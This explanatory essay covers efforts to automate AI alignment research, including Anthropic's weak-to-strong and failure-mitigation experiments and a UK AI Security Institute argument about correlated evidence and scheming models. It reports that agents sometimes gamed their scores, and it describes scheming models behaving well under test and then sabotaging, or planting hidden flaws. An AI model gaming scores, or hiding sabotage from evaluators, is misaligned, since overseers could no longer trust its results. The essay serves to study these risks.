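Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, trained AIs with this method on questions about long texts. The AIs exploited the estimator's weaknesses or settled into uninformative answers instead of learning to argue truthfully. Guan and Hou attribute the failure to a mismatch between the theory's incentives and what models can learn from this kind of training, and say that the models' small size does not fully explain it. But both debaters were versions of Llama 3.2 with only a billion parameters, and even before training, the estimator sometimes failed to give a valid probability. A test with models that can reliably follow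 the rules would provide much better evidence about the method.

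## AI doing AI safety research: conclusions nobody can yet confirm

Debate and similar methods need much more research, and AI companies hope that AI will do a lot of it. In April 2026 Anthropic published an experiment in which nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 worked on an open problem in alignment research, which is research on how to make AI systems act as people intend. The problem is how to train a strong model with only a weaker model as its teacher. The weak model represents people, and the strong model represents a future AI that knows more than they do.

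Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, had a small model judge which of two chatbot replies was better. The agents had to find the best way for a model eight times larger to learn from those judgements, many of them wrong. The researchers scored each method by the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (student − weak teacher) / (fully supervised student − weak teacher).

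Each term is a model's accuracy on new examples. The student is the strong model after training with the method, and the fully supervised student is the same model after training on correct answers. If the teacher is right 60 per cent of the time and the fully supervised student 80 per cent, a student that reaches 75 per cent has a PGR of 0.75.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached a score of 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, working a combined 800 hours at a cost of about $18,000, or $22 an hour. They could submit answers for scoring an unlimited number of times, so the 0.97 partly reflects picking the best of many attempts.

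Other tasks are therefore a better test. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the agents' best method scored 0.94 when the models judged mathematical answers and 0.47 when they judged code, still double the human result. Another of the agents' methods scored 0.75 on mathematics but worsened the results on code.

Anthropic also tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4, using the systems that train its commercial models. The improvement was 0.5 points, too small to distinguish from chance. In its announcement, Anthropic called this the agents' most effective method, but Wen and colleagues report that it had scored 0.78, so the best method may still be untested at that scale. They suspect the improvement was small because they used too crude a measure of which replies the larger model itself preferred.

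A second experiment, in August, gave agents a more practical job. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had Claude Opus 4.8 agents train small open models to stop misbehaving in ten ways, such as deceiving people, flattering them or giving in to cleverly worded harmful requests. Five agents worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. The researchers scored the models on several public benchmarks and kept another one hidden to check whether the improvement was genuine.

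Anthropic reports that the agents closed between 26 and 96 per cent of the gap between a model's original score and a perfect one. For all ten failures, the top method also improved scores on the hidden benchmark, and the gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger. Twenty-eight safety researchers had up to eight hours to propose methods for seven of the failures, and the agents' best method beat the best human proposal on all seven. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison, because the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results and the agents' result was the best of about 150 attempts.

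The models were not supposed to lose other abilities, but the check for this was loose. In all ten cases the trained model got worse at following precise instructions, and in five the drop was 9.5 to 12 points. Every model passed because each drop was within its margin of error, but a drop in all ten cases is hard to explain by chance.

Chen and colleagues also had Claude Sonnet 5 write training data for an early version of a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, the early version scored 65 per cent on an automated audit of its behaviour, compared with 72 per cent for the version that Anthropic released. Sonnet 5 was working to raise the score on the same audit, so the comparison probably makes its results look better than they are.

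In both experiments, agents sometimes gamed the score, and the researchers disqualified the attempts they caught. Another version of the August paper has a more cautious title that fits the evidence better, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026).

### Problems that come with a score

In both experiments, the agents could tell from a number whether an idea had worked. Anthropic chose the April problem for that reason and says most alignment problems are not nearly as neat.

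Calculating PGR requires correct answers, both to mark the student's work and to train the fully supervised model. Wen and colleagues had those answers, but people supervising an AI that knows more than they do would not. They could still use a method the agents had found, but they could not measure how much of the gap it recovered.

Benchmarks for deception or flattery exist because people have seen these failures and know what to look for. Chen and colleagues point out that other failures have no benchmark, because they are new or seemed too minor in weaker models, so agents have nothing to improve against. Known failures also need more than one benchmark, because when the agents worked on a single one, the improvement did not carry over to other tests.

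*Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench*, a LessWrong post (frmsaul, 2026), recommends turning more safety problems into tasks with a numerical score, so that people have time for everything else. But people must still decide which scores are worth raising, and some questions are hard to score, such as whether a safety technique will keep working on smarter models.

*Three types of automated alignment work* (Cotton-Barratt, 2026) distinguishes between running experiments, making particular systems better aligned, and conceptual research, which includes working out what to aim for and how to measure it. Anthropic's agents did the first two, after people had already decided what to measure.

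### Errors that survive review

In a UK AI Security Institute paper on automated alignment, Bowkis, Buhl, Pfau and Irving discuss work that has no score to measure success. They argue that handing this work to AI could convince a developer that a dangerous model is safe, even if none of the agents is trying to deceive anyone.

In one hypothetical scenario, a developer uses each generation of agents to help decide whether the next is safe to release. All the research is used to estimate a single probability, that the new model is scheming, which means covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden goal. A low estimate is useful only if it is accurate.

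Nobody can measure that probability directly, because this would mean putting the model where it could do serious harm and seeing whether it did. Researchers instead study substitutes, such as honesty tests, signals inside the network or experiments on weaker models. Someone must then judge how much a good result on a substitute reveals about the new model. This task is fuzzy, and experts can all make the same mistake. Work that looks clear-cut also involves similar judgements. For example, an agent that tests a model for bad behaviour has to choose which behaviours to look for, what scenario to build and how to interpret the result.

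Training models on reviewers' approval tends to leave in the errors that reviewers miss, and current models already oversell unfinished work. Agents can also write papers much faster than people can read them, so reviewers may give each paper less time. Errors in a measure would spread furthest. People invented PGR, but if agents eventually invent the measures that other agents try to score well on, one overlooked flaw could affect every study that uses the measure.

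AI-run research is already often hard to check. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Research Agents*, examined 24 systems that carry out scientific research, 22 of them from the era of large language models. Developers had released code for 83 per cent of the systems, but they had released the random seeds or logs needed to reproduce a run for only 38 per cent.

Agents may also make mistakes that human reviewers do not expect. In an example from Bowkis and colleagues, an agent names a file "scheming_test.py", which reveals to the model being evaluated that this is a scheming test. A human researcher would be unlikely to do this, but a reviewer who thought to check could fix it in seconds. Subtler clues would be much harder to find, because models can sometimes recognise who wrote a text from details that people don't notice. Eventually agents may offer arguments that no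 person can follow.

### Ten studies that count as one

Even if every study is sound, the developer can combine them wrongly. Suppose a developer starts with odds of 1 to 4 that a model is unsafe, which is a 20 per cent chance. Ten studies then give reassuring results, each of them half as likely from an unsafe model as from a safe one. If the studies are independent, each halves the odds:

¼ × (½)¹⁰ = 1/4,096.

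A developer starts with odds of 1 to 4 that its model is unsafe, and ten studies each appear to halve those odds. The chance that the model is unsafe falls to about 0.02 per cent, and the developer releases it. But all ten studies may rely on the same theory of what drives a model's behaviour. If they overlap so completely that they count as one study, they halve the odds only once, to 1 to 8, and the chance that the model is unsafe is still 11 per cent.

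Real studies would probably fall between these extremes. Suppose the shared theory has a 10 per cent chance of being wrong, and that if it is wrong, all ten studies give reassuring results whether or not the model is safe. Otherwise the studies are independent, and a safe model always passes them.

| How the ten studies are related (invented figures) | Odds that the model is unsafe | Probability |
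|---|---|---|
| Fully independent | 1 to 4,096 | 0.02% |
| Independent unless a shared theory is wrong (10% chance) | about 1 to 40 | 2.5% |
| So alike that they count as one study | 1 to 8 | 11% |

A hundred more studies of the same kind would barely change the 2.5 per cent, because almost all of the remaining risk comes from the theory. The developer would learn far more by testing the theory.

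Studies can share weaknesses because the agents had the same training, the human reviewers have the same biases, or the whole field uses the same methods. Some of these links are obvious, such as two papers using the same technique, but others may be unknown. Shared weaknesses can also appear suddenly. If a new model learned to manipulate its own training, every study that had assumed this was impossible would fail at once. Asking an agent to select the few most important papers would make the evidence easier to combine, but the resulting estimate would depend on that agent's selection. Bowkis and colleagues think that existing versions of debate don't solve the problem either, because they offer no good way to combine uncertain verdicts whose errors are linked.

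Anthropic's experiments provide some evidence that AI agents doing research tend to produce similar ideas. Without different starting points, the April agents quickly settled on similar ideas and made much less progress. In August, 98 per cent of the agents' methods for reducing flattery used the same basic approach. But those agents also shared a survey of earlier research and could see each other's results, which might make a human team converge too.

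Most sciences can recover from this kind of mistake. Later experiments contradict a bad theory, or a machine built on it fails, and researchers revise their views. This works better in physics than in psychology, where hypotheses are harder to test. In safety research, releasing the model may be the test that exposes an overconfident estimate, and the harm could come before anyone can correct the mistake.

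Human safety researchers also share assumptions and miss errors, and they can't safely test their conclusions either. The institute's paper gives good reasons to expect that automation will make these problems worse, but does not measure by how much. If AI also found errors that people would have missed, the overall result could still be an improvement.

### The case for automating the research

Jan Leike, one of the researchers behind the April experiment, thinks that research, too, is easier to check than to produce, so people could let AI produce most of it and concentrate on judging the results. *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022) cites an experiment at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. By Leike's estimate, writing a paper takes more than 1,000 hours, and four reviewers together spend about 12 hours on it. Even so, separate committees agreed on whether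 to accept a paper 77 per cent of the time.

That figure is less impressive than it looks, because committees that reject most papers will often agree by chance. Two committees that each accepted a quarter of the papers at random would agree 62.5 per cent of the time. Agreement also does not show that the reviewers were right.

Leike has a stronger argument about human research. If recognising good alignment research were no easier than producing it, someone who solved the alignment problem could not convince anyone else, and every AI developer would have to find the solution independently. Anyone who thinks people could solve the problem without AI must therefore believe that people can judge each other's work. A critic could reply that people know much more about how a human colleague works than about how an AI does.

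In *Alignment is not solved* (January 2026), Leike adds that people need an AI that is as good as they are at alignment research and that they can trust to do it well. Its work would be in their own field, so they could read and understand it. They would not need to check the work of a superintelligence, at least not at first. If people can work out how to align one, an AI that matches them could too, and much faster.

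The April experiment supports part of this. Wen and colleagues say they spent far less time understanding and verifying the agents' solutions than they would have spent proposing their own. They also expect that agents trained only to get good results will eventually produce hard-to-verify ideas.

Leike concedes that Anthropic worked on hard fuzzy tasks for much of 2025 but made little progress. It did find ways to measure progress in several areas of safety research. Agents could make up for poor judgement by trying many ideas and replicating the most interesting results. Judgement takes up only a small part of researchers' time, so they would get much more done even if AI automated only the engineering.

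Repeating a result protects against chance errors but not against a mistake that every attempt shares. A reader of Leike's 2022 essay argued that human science corrects itself because separate groups make different errors, and that a field staffed by copies of one model would lose this protection. Leike also identified a harder case, in which a malicious AI could plant a hidden flaw in a model merely by controlling the randomness in its training. A reviewer who did not know this was possible would miss the flaw.

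The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), explains how people could trust research they can only partly check. A manager may be able to catch an employee's honest mistakes but not bugs the employee has deliberately hidden. The review is still enough if the manager has other reasons to believe the employee is not hiding anything. With AI, those reasons could come from extensive studies of how the system behaves and from tools that reveal what happens inside it.

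Carlsmith also thinks much alignment research resembles ordinary experimental science, which people have a good record of judging. Researchers can run quick experiments on AI models and look inside them, which is much harder with a brain. Carlsmith is more worried about conceptual research, where people can only think and argue, and often keep disagreeing.

The plan is therefore to automate experimental work first and use that work to find out which ways of checking conceptual research succeed. People can build an AI that does conceptual research without doing much of that research themselves, just as they could build an AI physicist without first making new discoveries in physics, so the plan is not circular.

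A developer who wants to hand over conceptual safety research to an AI must first show that the AI is safe enough to do it, which means combining many kinds of evidence into one estimate. Carlsmith accepts that this is partly a conceptual task too, but thinks people could probably manage it without much help from AI. Bowkis and colleagues are less confident, because they think people are systematically bad at this kind of judgement.

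Commercial pressure may help make AI safety research easier to check, because companies that want AI to design products or cure diseases also need to evaluate work that has no simple score, so they will invest in learning how. In a comment on Carlsmith's *Can we safely automate alignment research*, one reader objects that companies can ultimately judge how capable their AI is by the money it earns, but must rely on fallible human judgement to decide whether it is aligned. Carlsmith also acknowledges that a company can try again if bad research ruins a training run, but may not be able to after it releases a dangerous model.

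### Learning from tasks that people can check

Developers could also train AI on research tasks with known answers and rely on its skill carrying over to tasks without them. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of training an AI to predict the results of existing honesty tests, in the hope that it will learn to design better ones. The two tasks overlap because both require understanding why models lie. But if the existing tests measure honesty badly, the AI will learn to predict bad measurements. And without a way to judge the new tests, nobody can tell whether the training worked.

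Carlsmith suggests approaching the uncheckable tasks gradually. If people can check physics problems at the first two levels of difficulty but not the third, they can train an AI on the first level and test it on the second. Good results would be some evidence that it will also do well on the third. Similarly, Anthropic hopes that the April research will lead to agents finding training methods that let a weak teacher supervise a strong student in many fields. Developers could then use those methods to train AI to judge fuzzy tasks.

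The April results don't yet show that this would work. The best method's PGR fell by half between mathematics and code, even though both tasks involved judging whether an answer was correct. Designing an honesty test and predicting the result of one are much less alike than those two tasks. But the agents worked with very small models, and a larger model might generalise better.

### Experiments that would test both sides

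Carlsmith and the institute's researchers propose several experiments. All of the experiments use questions whose answers the experimenters already know, so that they can grade the results.

| Experiment | Result that favours automation | Result that favours the institute's argument |
|---|---|---|
| Non-specialists use AI to reproduce recent research that the AI has never seen | They get the right results | They accept convincing but wrong ones |
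| One team has an agent hide errors in a set of papers, and another looks for them with AI help | The second team finds almost all of them | Serious errors survive |
| Agents forecast events that tend to happen together | They allow for the links | They treat the events as independent |
| An AI trained on easy problems tackles harder ones that experts can still check | It does about as well | Its errors increase or become harder to notice |

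A poor result would be stronger evidence than a good one. If reviewers cannot find errors in research whose answers are known, there is little reason to trust them where the answers are unknown. If they do find the errors, someone still has to judge whether they would do as well on such research, and that judgement is another fuzzy task. A scheming AI could also do honest work whenever it suspected a test, so good behaviour in these experiments would not rule out later sabotage.

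Developers could measure shared blind spots by having two AI models review the same safety studies for planted errors. Suppose each model catches 70 per cent of the errors. If their mistakes are independent, they will both miss 9 per cent of the errors, but if they have the same blind spots, they will both miss 30 per cent. Running the test with two copies of one model, and then with models from different companies, would show how much independence a developer gains by using a competitor's AI as a reviewer.
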